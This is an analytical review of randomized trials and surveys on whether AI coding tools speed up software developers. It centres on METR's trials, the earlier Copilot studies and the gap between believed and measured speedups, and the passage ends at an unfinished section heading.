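The AI tools might have helped more if they had generated more text. Developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of AI-allowed issues and its chat on 48%, but these features usually generated only a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text). A method that uses more tokens is to have several agents attempt the same issue and another model choose the best answer. The trial provides no evidence about such methods. But Becker and colleagues note that earlier experiments found speedups with similarly little output, so low output cannot explain why their result differed.

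### Larger tasks or longer code

METR fixed the description of each issue in advance, but developers still had some freedom in how much to do. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, where forecast hours are how long they had expected the work to take without AI. If AI had no effect on the amount of code, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 16% of the time (p = 0.16).

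If the extra lines are real, they may be tests or features that developers would otherwise have skipped, in which case AI-allowed issues took longer partly because developers delivered more. Or the AI may have written longer code to do the same job, which gives reviewers more to read for no benefit. The developers' comments support both possibilities. One said that without AI they would have put less work into getting the project's Python tools right. Another said that the scope of a task did not vary, because they knew from experience how a change should be made.

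Becker and colleagues used a survey to test whether growing tasks caused the slowdown. Developers who noticed their tasks growing lost less time than the others, which counts against this explanation. However, the result depends on how well developers remembered their work and on what each of them considered growth.

Developers wrote 47% more code and took 19% more time, both relative to the forecasts, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour. A researcher who measured productivity by lines of code could have reported an increase from the same work.

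Lijo argues that a figure for time saved means little without a count of the errors that get through, ideally from a blind check of finished work in both conditions. The closest measure in METR's data is the time developers spent on changes after review, which was about 5 minutes longer per issue with AI, with an interval from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more. The developers all said they submitted only high-quality pull requests, and Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in quality. Even if the 5-minute difference is real, it is about 4% of a two-hour issue, so poor first versions cannot explain most of the slowdown.

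### Few developers and overlapping tasks

Lijo also recalculated the uncertainty from having only 16 developers, using a small-sample method that repeats the estimate with one developer left out each time. The resulting interval runs from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more, so it just includes zero. METR's own interval allowing for clustering by developer runs from 1.6% to 39.0% more time. In simulations with 16 workers, the small-sample method's intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, which is the intended rate, compared with 91% for a common alternative.

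Lijo presents this as a sign of how sensitive the result is, not as a reason to reject it, which seems right. Whether the interval ends just above or just below zero makes little practical difference, and a large speedup for these developers still fits the data poorly. The small number of participants makes the estimate imprecise but doesn't bias it.

Recht's objection, that one issue can affect the time another takes, would remain even with thousands of developers. If *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the assignments of all *n* issues, each 1 for AI-allowed and 0 for AI-disallowed, and *T*ᵢ is the time for issue *i*, the usual analysis assumes that

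*T*ᵢ(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) = *T*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ)

Statisticians call it interference when the condition assigned to one task affects the outcome of another. It is a particular risk when the same people work in both conditions, as they did here. A developer who explores part of a project with AI may remember what they learned and finish a related AI-disallowed issue sooner, which would make AI look worse than it is. AI would also look worse than it is if it saved developers' energy for the issues they had to do by hand, or if they started an AI-allowed issue tired from a hard AI-disallowed one. If they instead started an AI-disallowed issue tired from a hard AI-allowed one, AI would look better than it is.

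Working on two issues at once, which METR permitted, can also cause interference. Suppose an agent spends 20 minutes on an AI-allowed issue while the developer fixes another by hand. METR told developers to count only active work, so those 20 minutes should count only toward the issue fixed by hand. A developer who just noted when each issue began and ended would count them twice, overstating the time spent on the AI-allowed issue by 20 minutes.

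The recordings suggest that this kind of double counting was a minor problem in early 2025. Waiting took up about 4% of the time on AI-allowed issues. Even if all of that waiting time was double counted, removing it would lower the time ratio only from 1.19 to 1.14. At least one participant also recalled working on one task at a time. The problem grew as agents improved, and in its later trial METR considered reported times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

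Nobody measured learning or tiredness, so no such limit applies to interference from either. METR has since considered assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would avoid most of this interference. It notes that such a trial would be less able to detect an effect and would give developers even more reason to refuse to take part.

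## The trials that found speedups, and what they counted

Most randomized trials before METR's had found that programmers with AI finished sooner or produced more. They tested the tools of 2022 to 2024, mainly assistants that suggest code as the user types, so their figures don't describe current agents. But they help in interpreting METR's result because they show how much a trial's result depends on what researchers measure. Some trials timed participants on the same exercise, while others counted what employees produced in their usual jobs.

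### Time on a set exercise

The best-known trial tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests lines and whole functions of code, in May and June 2022 (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). The researchers, some of whom worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, hired 95 freelancers through the job site Upwork. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot after watching a one-minute introductory video. The other 50 could use web search or anything else except Copilot.

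Every participant had to write the same toy web server in JavaScript. It took the text of a request and returned the text of the correct response, such as a page or an error message, without handling real network traffic. The clock started when a participant received the template and stopped when their code first passed all twelve tests, which they could read in advance. Faster participants earned more, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

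The freelancers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). These averages cover only the 35 people in each group who completed the task and a survey, which undoes some of the randomization. Leaving out the dropouts is unlikely to explain the speedup, however. If they were mostly slow workers, excluding them lowers the average time more for the group without Copilot, which lost 15 people, than for the Copilot group, which lost 10.

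Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, used a task closer to an engineer's normal work. In the summer of 2024, they randomly assigned 96 full-time Google engineers to work with or without three of the company's AI features. One completed code, another adapted pasted code to its surroundings, and the third changed code in response to a written request. The engineers received ten files of unfamiliar code, totaling 474 lines, and had to build a service that recorded messages from a fictional product.

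The engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes and those without it 114, or 16% less time. On a logarithmic scale, which gives a few very long times less weight, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance alone (p = 0.038). But the AI group happened to include more people who code for at least five hours a day (44% compared with 28%), who were faster at the exercise anyway. One analysis that ignores this imbalance gives 26% less time. Adjusting for it gives the headline figure of 21% less, with an interval from 40% less to 3% more, which includes zero.

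The two trials' intervals overlap between time ratios of 0.60 and 0.79, so chance could explain much of the wide gap between their estimates. Two other experiments gave similar results. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, describe a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 participants solved Python problems 42% faster with Copilot. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found time savings similar to Peng and colleagues' in an experiment with more than 40 of its own developers.

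Exercises like these suit AI partly because the instructions contain everything the programmer needs, so it doesn't matter that a model lacks a project's unwritten knowledge. Small web servers are also a common programming exercise, and Copilot was probably trained on many of them. The code only has to pass the tests, and nobody has to maintain it afterwards.

By the earlier arithmetic, trying an AI tool saves time when *h*/*T* is less than the chance of success. Someone new to the code takes a long time to do the task by hand, so *T* is large, and ready-made tests make the AI's output quick to check, so *h* stays small. However, Peng and colleagues' participants had almost no practice with Copilot, and more practice might have increased their speedup.

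### Pull requests at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three experiments that firms had run on their own developers to help decide whether to adopt Copilot. Microsoft enrolled 1,746 developers in September 2022 and invited a random half to use it. Accenture, a consulting company, enrolled 320 in Southeast Asia in July 2023 and gave 61% of them access, along with training and encouragement from managers. An unnamed electronics manufacturer gave all 3,054 participants access in random order over about six weeks. After exclusions, 4,867 developers remained across the three firms.

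The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. It rose by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%.

This figure applies to developers who adopted Copilot, and many who received the offer did not. Only 8.5% of the invited Microsoft developers signed up in the first two weeks, rising to 42.5% after reminders five months later. Simply comparing adopters with everyone else would bring back the selection effect that randomization is meant to remove. Cui and colleagues instead start from the random offer and scale up its effect:

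effect on adopters = effect of the offer ÷ difference in adoption between the two groups

In Microsoft's first 29 weeks, offering developers Copilot raised pull requests by 3.9%, which corresponds to a 22% increase among adopters. These figures imply that adoption averaged about 18 percentage points higher among invited developers, since 3.9 ÷ 0.18 is about 22. The adopter estimate is valid only if the offer changed output solely by getting people to use Copilot, and scaling up the effect this way also scales up its uncertainty.

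For Microsoft and Accenture combined, offering developers AI tools raised pull requests by an estimated 4.7%, with an interval from 2% fewer to 12% more. METR's 19% slowdown is also the effect of allowing AI, whether or not developers used it on a given issue. In that respect 4.7% is the closer comparison, although METR's developers used their tools far more consistently than Microsoft's did.

The headline figure also depends on Cui and colleagues' decision to give more weight to weeks when adoption differed most between the groups. This is sensible because the other weeks contain little information about Copilot's effect. Without this weighting, the estimate falls to 19%, with a standard error of 15 points, and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The Microsoft trial accounts for nearly two-thirds of the weight in the combined figure because the other two trials gave less precise results.

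Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. The experiment's records of who used Copilot were incomplete, and its estimate was a 39% decrease in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this experiment lowers the combined estimate of the increase from 26% to 21%. The evidence suggests that pull requests increased among adopters, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

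Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and labour productivity*, reported a larger effect at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. Two departments received a coding model called CodeFuse in September 2023, and the researchers matched their 335 programmers with similar people among 884 colleagues elsewhere. The programmers with CodeFuse produced 55% more lines of code. This figure appears to be a difference in logarithms, which approximates a percentage only when it is small. If so, the actual increase was about 73%. The researchers call their study a field experiment, but the programmers were not randomly assigned, so other changes in those two departments that autumn could have contributed to the increase.

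### How counts can rise without more work

Any count of output depends on the size of the unit:

number of units = total work ÷ average work per unit

If Copilot made developers' pull requests a fifth smaller, the same work would produce 25% more of them, which is almost the whole effect that Cui and colleagues found. They argue that a company's customs keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. This is plausible for a tool that completes lines of code, but their main results include no measure of size. Customs do differ between firms. Before the experiments, Microsoft developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week and Accenture developers 0.13. In the raw data, one Microsoft developer has 892 pull requests in a single week, presumably from an automated process.

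Counts of commits and builds are further removed from finished work. A developer can double the number of commits by saving changes twice as often. A build is an attempt to turn the code into a working program. In Accenture's later experiment, adopters ran 92% more builds, but the share that succeeded fell by 17%. The rise in pull requests could easily have been due to chance. Cui and colleagues raise the possibility that these developers were accepting Copilot's suggestions and running builds to test them.

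A company can present a rise in successful builds as good news even if the success rate has fallen. A team with 92% more builds and a success rate 17% lower would have roughly 59% more successful builds, as well as many more failures. GitHub's *Research* (2024), a post about Copilot at Accenture, treats an 84% increase in successful builds as evidence of better code, but the increase alone doesn't show whether the success rate rose.

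Lines of code are the easiest measure to inflate because the AI writes some of them. At Ant Group, lines taken directly from CodeFuse accounted for up to a third of the increase. Gambacorta and colleagues attribute the rest to time saved, but they did not measure whether the longer code did more.

Counts can also miss real gains. A developer who spends the saved hours helping colleagues or planning the next release will not submit more pull requests. Cui and colleagues give this as one reason to expect a smaller effect at work than in an exercise. They also found no sign that Copilot lowered quality at Microsoft, where reviewers approved a larger share of adopters' work.

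### The results on a common scale

The table converts results to time ratios where possible. Converting lines of code doesn't make sense, because there is little reason to think that a line written with AI represents as much work as one written without it.

| Study | People and tool | Measure | Result with AI (95% interval) | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers, Copilot | Time to write a toy web server | 56% less (21% to 89% less) | 0.44 (0.11 to 0.79) |
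| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers, three internal features | Time to build a message-recording service | 21% less (40% less to 3% more) | 0.79 (0.60 to 1.03) |
| Cui and colleagues, adopters | 4,867 developers at three firms, Copilot | Pull requests per week | 26% more (6% to 46% more) | 0.79 (0.68 to 0.94), if hours and size are unchanged |
| Cui and colleagues, everyone offered the tool | Microsoft and Accenture developers, Copilot | Pull requests per week | 5% more (2% fewer to 12% more) | 0.96 (0.90 to 1.02), if hours and size are unchanged |
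| Gambacorta and colleagues, not randomized | 1,219 Ant Group programmers, CodeFuse | Lines of code | 55% more | Cannot be converted |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers, mostly Cursor | Time on their own issues | 19% more (2% to 39% more) | 1.19 (1.02 to 1.39) |

Statisticians also compare unlike measures by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the outcome between observations. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) did this for 14 productivity studies published from 2022 to 2025, four of them not randomized. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory exercises, 0.19 in company studies and 0.01 in open-source studies, and the last two did not differ significantly from zero.

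This pattern fits the view that exercises favour AI, but measuring effects in standard deviations may exaggerate the gap between exercises and workplaces, because workplace measures are noisier. Before Microsoft's experiment, weekly pull requests had a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of about 1.5, because developers submitted none in most weeks. A 26% increase is about 0.22 pull requests, or 0.15 standard deviations. In Google's exercise, where times varied less relative to their mean, a 21% reduction in time is about 0.35 standard deviations. Both results correspond to a time ratio of 0.79, but Google's looks more than twice as large when measured in standard deviations.

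Maier and colleagues also added the studies one at a time in order of publication. The running average settled near 0.33 while models improved rapidly, which they take as a sign that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. If so, rising benchmark scores would be a poor guide to faster work. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only 14 studies, a running average moves slowly, and the later studies may have differed in their tasks and participants as well as their models.

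### Differences by experience

Several of these studies report that less experienced programmers gained more. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of studies suggests, partly because each study defines "experience" differently.

Peng and colleagues measured experience as years of professional programming. The estimated time saving was about 8 minutes smaller for each extra year, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). Cui and colleagues used time at the company instead. Among Microsoft employees who adopted Copilot, newer employees submitted 39% more pull requests and longer-serving ones 13% more, but this gap could also be due to chance. Without the weighting by adoption, the estimate for longer-serving employees becomes 18% fewer, so it is unclear whether Copilot helped or hindered them.

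At Ant Group, programmers with a year or less of work experience produced 67% more code, while the increase among the rest was not statistically significant. The more experienced group asked CodeFuse for help about 70% less often, but accepted its suggestions at nearly the same rate when they did ask. They may have gained less simply because they used it less. At Microsoft, too, employees who had been there longer were less likely to adopt Copilot and more likely to abandon it after trying it.

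Paradis and colleagues suggest the reverse, that senior engineers may benefit more from AI, with almost no support from their data. Senior engineers did the exercise faster overall, but the effect of AI did not differ reliably with seniority (p = 0.71).

METR's developers differed in having worked for years on the code they were changing, and none of these measures captures that. A senior Google engineer was as new to the exercise's ten files as a junior one. Comparing juniors with seniors therefore can't show whether familiarity explains METR's slowdown.

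### The reply that METR's sample is the unusual one

METR studied unusual people, which limits where the slowdown applies, as Becker and colleagues accept. Few programmers know their code as well as these participants did or work to such strict standards, and there were only 16 of them, compared with thousands in Cui and colleagues' study.

Other developers won't necessarily get the speedups found in the earlier trials. Freelancers writing a toy server quickly for a bonus are at least as far from ordinary employment as maintainers are. The field experiments had more typical participants but found only a modest and uncertain effect on a count. METR's developers did worse despite having much stronger models than anyone in the trials of 2022 to 2024, so the age of the tools can't explain the difference.

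Another reply is that all these trials are out of date because they did not test agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes every earlier study in the economics of AI assistance as a test of code completion or chat. METR's trial is a partial exception because its developers often used Cursor's agent. But *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that this agent had limited abilities and that developers worked alongside it instead of letting it finish tasks alone.

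Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, write that some randomized field experiments with AI found no significant change in merged pull requests, while others found a significant increase. They estimate that agents increased merged pull requests at Microsoft by 24%, but their comparison did not use random assignment.

### Maintaining the code and learning from it

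Time saved today could be lost later if AI-assisted code is harder to change. Borg and colleagues tested this in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who extended them without AI.

The new participants took about as long whether or not the original author had used AI, and the quality of their code did not differ significantly either. Borg and colleagues measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow. CodeScene, the lead author's employer, produces this score. Their analysis suggests that AI helped the next developer only slightly, if at all, and they found no consistent sign of harm.

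In the first phase, the median completion time was 31% shorter with AI. Borg and colleagues treat this as observational because only the second phase was a randomized trial.

The maintenance result is reassuring, but it covers only one change to one application soon after it was written. Such a test would not reveal problems that build up over years, and agents can produce far more code at once than the assistants of 2024. Borg and colleagues single out two risks for future study: bloated code, and developers who gradually stop understanding their own programs because they leave more of the thinking to AI.

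Some evidence on understanding comes from education. Maier and colleagues combined ten studies of programming courses, with 1,069 participants, and found no reliable effect of AI on exam results. On average, students with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, with an interval from 0.18 lower to 0.47 higher. Three of the studies let students use AI in the exam, so the average mixes what students learned with how well they performed using the tool. The participants were also school and university students, who may learn differently from working programmers taking on an unfamiliar library.

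### One hundred and eighty-seven measures

The trials above use only a few of the measures that researchers have used. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different markers, their term for anything researchers use as a sign of productivity or something related to it. Half the papers used six or fewer. Besides time and output, the markers include satisfaction, stress and the perceived accuracy of the AI. A randomized trial may not measure output at all. Butler and Haniyur (2024), in *Dear Diary*, ran one at a large software company to study developers' beliefs, and found that regular use led developers to see the tools as more useful and enjoyable but no more trustworthy.

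Even "task completion time" can mean direct timing, ratings on a scale or answers in interviews. Wittig and colleagues conclude that such results can usually be compared only by direction, so they counted positive, negative, mixed and neutral results instead of averaging effect sizes.

They also listed the background factors, such as experience or task difficulty, that researchers had discussed as possible influences on their results. The 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity discussed 44 such factors, 21 of which appeared only in METR's paper. Half of the papers discussed one factor or none. So when two trials disagree, at least one of them often lacks the information needed to explain why.

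In those 27 papers, 63% of the results were positive, 10% were negative and most of the rest were neutral. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71% favoured AI, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures.

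## Believed speedup and measured speedup

Programmers tend to estimate larger speedups from AI than measurements of their work show. In the studies reviewed in *Vibe Coding*, users and vendors report the largest gains and independent measurements show the smallest, with the extremes roughly 70 percentage points apart. Those studies differ in their people, tools and tasks, but METR's 2025 trial allows a direct comparison because Becker and colleagues collected forecasts, later estimates and working times from the same developers.

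Before each coin flip, developers forecast how long the issue would take with and without AI, and their forecasts were 24% lower with AI. After the study, each developer rated AI's effect on their speed over the whole period, where 2 meant twice as fast, 1 meant no difference, and 0.5 meant half as fast. Weighted by the number of issues each developer completed, the ratings correspond to 20% less time.

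METR also asked outside experts to predict the result, after telling them about the trial's design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI. It offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate forecast, and about a third up to $100. Under the $50 formula, an expert who predicted that AI would cut task time by 39% would have earned about $18.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Time ratio |
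|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, before each issue | 24% less | 0.76 |
| The same developers, after the study | 20% less | 0.80 |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less | 0.61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 0.62 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 1.19 |

The developers later estimated that AI had reduced their completion time by 20%, but the measured time was 19% higher with AI, a difference of 39 percentage points. AI-allowed issues therefore took about 1.5 times as long as the developers' estimate implied (1.19 / 0.80 ≈ 1.49).

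The evidence for this misjudgement is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The trial's interval starts at 2% more time, which is close to zero but far from the developers' estimate of 20% less. Lijo's recalculated interval just includes zero, but it is also far from that estimate. In its essay on communicating the results, METR adds that the misjudgement seems more likely than the exact slowdown to appear in other settings, which is a reasonable guess that a single trial cannot confirm.

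### Good forecasts of length, bad forecasts of AI's effect

The developers were fairly good at predicting which issues would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for issues where AI was allowed and 0.59 for issues where it was not.

A correlation shows whether longer forecasts go with longer actual times, and it stays the same if every forecast is too low by the same proportion. Suppose a developer forecasts that three issues will take 30, 60 and 120 minutes with AI, but they take 50, 100 and 200. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every forecast is 40% too low. Developers could therefore know their projects well enough to rank the issues by length and still be wrong about how AI would affect the time they all take.

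Developers also had some idea of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues divided the issues into three groups by how much time developers had expected AI to save. In the top group, developers had forecast savings of at least a third but roughly broke even. The slowdown was larger where they had expected less help. Subgroup comparisons in such a small trial are weak evidence, but this one suggests that developers could tell better uses of AI from worse ones, even though they overestimated the savings in every group.

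### Why experience did not correct the belief

Developers did each issue either with or without AI, so to judge AI's effect they had to imagine how long a finished issue would have taken in the other condition.

Developers recorded their times and could have compared their averages in the two conditions, but each had only about 15 issues, and the times varied widely. Given the spread that Lijo reports, a developer whose true time ratio was 1.19 could easily have calculated a ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 from their own records. This is enough to explain why developers kept a mistaken belief through weeks of contrary experience, but not why the belief was optimistic to begin with.

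The experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', and the experts had not done any of the work, so the feeling of working with AI on these issues cannot explain their error. They may have relied on rising benchmark scores and the speedups in earlier trials, and the developers may have started from similar impressions. The trial did not test either possibility.

The developers may then have repeated their original expectation when asked what had happened. Their estimates before and after the study, 24% and 20%, are close. The exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after the last issue, so developers had time to forget details. METR's interview outline also asked what developers had expected shortly before asking what AI had done. If interviewers followed that order before developers filled in the exit survey, it may have encouraged consistent answers, but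 this too is untested.

Another explanation is that easier work seems to take less time. One developer said that issues with AI "felt like less effort", and another admitted not really thinking about some of the problems. A third noticed no difference in effort. These comments support the idea that AI made some work easier, but Becker and colleagues do not show that the developers who found the work easier misjudged their time more than the others did.

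A survey at the bank BNY Mellon suggests that engineers can like an AI coding tool without believing that it saves them much time. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 2,989 engineers about GitHub Copilot. While 86% were satisfied with it, around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was only 0.34, and nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied despite reporting savings of no more than half an hour. Chen and colleagues had no measured times to compare with these reports, so even these modest savings could be overestimates.

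The bank's question was also biased, because its answers ran from "No time savings" to "2+ hours per week" and engineers whom Copilot had slowed down could not report it. Wittig and colleagues warn of a similar problem with positively worded survey items, where people who had a bad experience can only disagree that they had a good one. METR's exit question did allow for a slowdown, so this bias cannot explain the developers' mistake.

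Becker and colleagues list over-optimism as a likely cause of the slowdown because it may have led developers to use AI too much. Their main evidence is the same pair of estimates, 24% and 20%. These show that the developers were too optimistic, but not that they would have used AI less or finished sooner if their expectations had been accurate.

### What 349 technical workers reported

A year later, people reported much larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI.

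METR expected answers about speed to overstate the benefit of AI, since people may use it for quick tasks of little importance. It therefore asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI.

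The median answers implied 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. The questions about months and fractions should have given matching results, because someone who would need two months without AI to do one month's work should say they would produce half the value. The answers differed noticeably, so the wording of the question affects the size of the reported gain.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates. The medians were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The first figure is close to what developers in the trial believed in early 2025, which was that AI meant 24% less time, or 1.32 times the speed. But those developers' measured speed with AI was only 0.84 times their speed without it, so the agreement between the two groups doesn't show that the survey figure is accurate.

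METR's own employees reported the lowest value gains of any group. METR suggests four possible reasons:

- They know about the gap found in the 2025 trial and have corrected for it.
- They know about the gap and have corrected too much.
- They do different kinds of work from the other respondents.
- They have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value.

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but the survey cannot distinguish between them.

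The respondents were not a representative sample. METR found them through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their networks. Those who replied may have thought more about AI than most people, or held unusual views on it. Half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

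METR excluded ten people whose responses had many signs of poor quality, such as contradictory answers. It notes that the median for speed can change depending on how strict this filter is.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who answered 10 times or more on at least two value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not fit its sense of what agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the other two. The check covered only the most extreme answers and relied on METR's own judgement, so it gives little idea of how accurate the median is.

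METR also asked participants what they would give up to keep their AI tools. The median participant was willing to give up 29% of their salary to keep access for a month. This is consistent with the tools being valuable, but METR considers it weak evidence because an AI model estimated the salaries, some people offered more than their whole wage, and employers get most of the benefit of faster work.

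### Staff surveys in safety assessments

AI companies survey their own staff to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Because the model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

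An outside assessment, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. An employee who thought it nearly impossible and one who put the chance at 49% would both have chosen "Unlikely", so the survey could not establish that the chance was very low. METR recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

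Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Still, questioning only the people who gave worrying answers can bias the result towards reassurance.

One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR said an accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly. METR also objected to a heading that described the capabilities as ones "we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low answers.

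METR cites its 2025 trial as a reason to doubt that employees can accurately judge whether a model could replace a colleague, as Anthropic's survey asked them to. The trial justifies caution, but it doesn't show which way Anthropic's staff were likely to err. Developers in the trial overestimated how much time AI saved them on their own work, which is a different judgment from the one Anthropic's staff made. A similar overestimate at Anthropic would have made the model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it was. The survey's wording and the selective follow-up could have had the opposite effect.

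METR relied on other evidence in accepting that the risk was very low, including its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated research during months of public use. In the summary of its original review, METR states that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research employees about Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general release, so public use could not provide a check on their answers. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with the model as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) acknowledges that the true gain was probably somewhat lower, citing METR's findings about developers' estimates as one reason.

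*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that the poll's headline number is also ambiguous. It could mean that last week's work would have taken 4 times as long without AI, or that AI helps the company as much as if all its staff did everything 4 times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The second would be a far larger benefit. The post's low-confidence guess is that the figure in this second sense was about 1.55.

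Anthropic's later estimate was also lower than 4 times. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The two statements are compatible, because employees can produce far more on their own projects without speeding up the company's overall research as much.

### What self-reports can still show

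Self-reports still have some value despite these problems. The 39-point gap comes from one trial of 16 people using the tools of early 2025. METR knows of no other study that compared survey answers with field experiment results for the same people and measure. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes an earlier study of Copilot at one firm in which participants instead underestimated their gains.

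Surveys tend to give higher speedup figures than experiments, but this doesn't prove that people exaggerate, because some of the difference may be real progress. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better.

The accuracy of a self-report also depends on what people have to estimate. In METR's trial, the developers' reported times gave nearly the same slowdown as their screen recordings. Their error came in estimating how much time AI had saved them, which required guessing how long the same work would have taken without it. This is a reason to trust a reported multiplier less than a record of hours.

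People can greatly overstate a speedup that is still real. Developers in the trial overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If METR's survey respondents overstated theirs by the same factor, correcting for it would lower the median from 3 times to 2, still a large speedup. The same correction would lower the value estimates from between 1.4 and 2 to between 0.9 and 1.3, a range that includes 1, meaning no gain. These figures are illustrations rather than corrected estimates, because there is no evidence that the factor stays the same for other people, newer tools or questions about value.

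Better surveys could reduce the uncertainty. METR recommends that AI companies define precisely what they are asking about and prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over individual staff. It also wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with what they later report. The Redwood Research post favors surveying employees who understand exactly what each measure means, even if they are not a representative sample.

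Surveys can also cover work that trials miss. In METR's later trial, 30 to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Such tasks are never randomized, but developers can still report in a survey how they did them and how long they took.

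## When developers refuse to work without AI: the later trials

METR began its second trial in August 2025 to find out how the effect of AI was changing as the tools improved. Ten of the original 16 developers and 47 new ones supplied data on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The median developer had ten years' experience. The procedure was much the same as before.

However, many open-source developers now used agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR recruited the new participants from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. It also paid everyone $50 an hour, down from $150.

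METR published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026). In both groups, tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 0.82 |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 0.96 |

Both intervals include zero effect. Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 6% less time, with an interval from 16% less to 5% more. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. If AI helps least with old projects that developers know very well, as the first trial suggested, we might expect the new recruits to gain more than the returning developers. They appeared to gain less, but the estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence against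 that idea.

The change since the first trial looks more substantial, from 19% more time to 18% less. Based on the published intervals, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the true effect had stayed the same. But this compares all 16 of the original developers with the ten who came back, who worked on different tasks and for a third of the pay. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* also estimates that repeats of the first trial could give anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even if AI did not improve, based on its assumption about how much effects vary between trials. That range is probably too wide for a comparison in which some of the same people took part twice.

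METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this on conversations with participants, and calls the trial's data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Bowley (2026) wrote *METR's developer productivity research* to correct posts that had presented the 18% as an established gain.

### The work that stayed out of the trial

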